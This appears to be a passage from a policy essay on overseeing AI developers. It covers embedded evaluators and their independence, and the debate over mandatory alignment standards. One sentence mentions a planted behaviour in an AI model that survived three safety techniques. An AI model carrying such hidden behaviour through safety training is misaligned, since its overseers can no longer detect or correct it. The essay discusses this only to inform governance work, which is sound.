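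Evaluators who worked in several laboratories could compare methods closely, which would help them judge whether an unfamiliar method was as safe as the usual one. However, they would need permission to share their findings, and developers will want to protect their trade secrets. If evaluators can report only to the host company, its rivals won't learn from the findings. Evaluators could instead send them to a regulator, which could publish the general lessons without naming the developer.

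Whether evaluators could resist pressure to be lenient depends on who chooses them, who pays them and who can remove them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the operator. But those inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers, whereas an evaluator whose place at an AI developer depended on a voluntary promise might have to leave after a disagreement.

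Many people with the right expertise have also worked for AI developers and may still own shares in them. To address the same problem with private overseers, Ball suggests making staff sell such shares and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. Both rules would suit embedded evaluators too. It would also help if developers didn't all hire the same evaluation firm, since that could repeat the problem they had with Irregular.

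### Where do the two sides disagree?

Supporters of standards generally don't want a law that names one alignment technique today, and critics generally still want some common rules. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that standard-setting favours uniformity over experiment, and doubt that it is necessarily the best way to regulate technology. Hadfield, Clark and Ball would all let governments license private overseers and remove bad ones.

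The underlying disagreement is about whether developers are more likely to skip precautions that work or to all follow precautions that don't. Making everyone adopt the same precautions can remove only the risk that comes from skipping them. If that were 20% of the total, universal adoption would remove at most 20%, and a feeling that the problem was under control might discourage people from looking for better methods. The Irregular incidents seem closer to the first kind of failure, while the planted behaviour that survived three safety techniques is an example of the second. Nobody has measured how the risk divides between them.

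The two sides also differ over whom to trust. Ball thinks a government regulator would be slow to adopt new technology and short of money. He points out that Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces US chip export controls, even though both parties support its work. Abiri is more worried about companies, which he says prefer freedom to accountability. Both could be right, since an underfunded agency would struggle to supervise either the developers or the private bodies that certify them.

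O'Keefe and colleagues and their critics also disagree about when to start. O'Keefe and colleagues expect new standards bodies to take several years to build, so they want to begin before researchers have found the best methods. Their critics fear that a committee with no proven technique will recommend whatever its members already use. A new body could reduce that risk by starting with test procedures, incident reports and secure testing, and recommending an alignment technique only after independent researchers had tested it against alternatives. But developers that had already invested in one technique would have a strong reason to push for an earlier decision.
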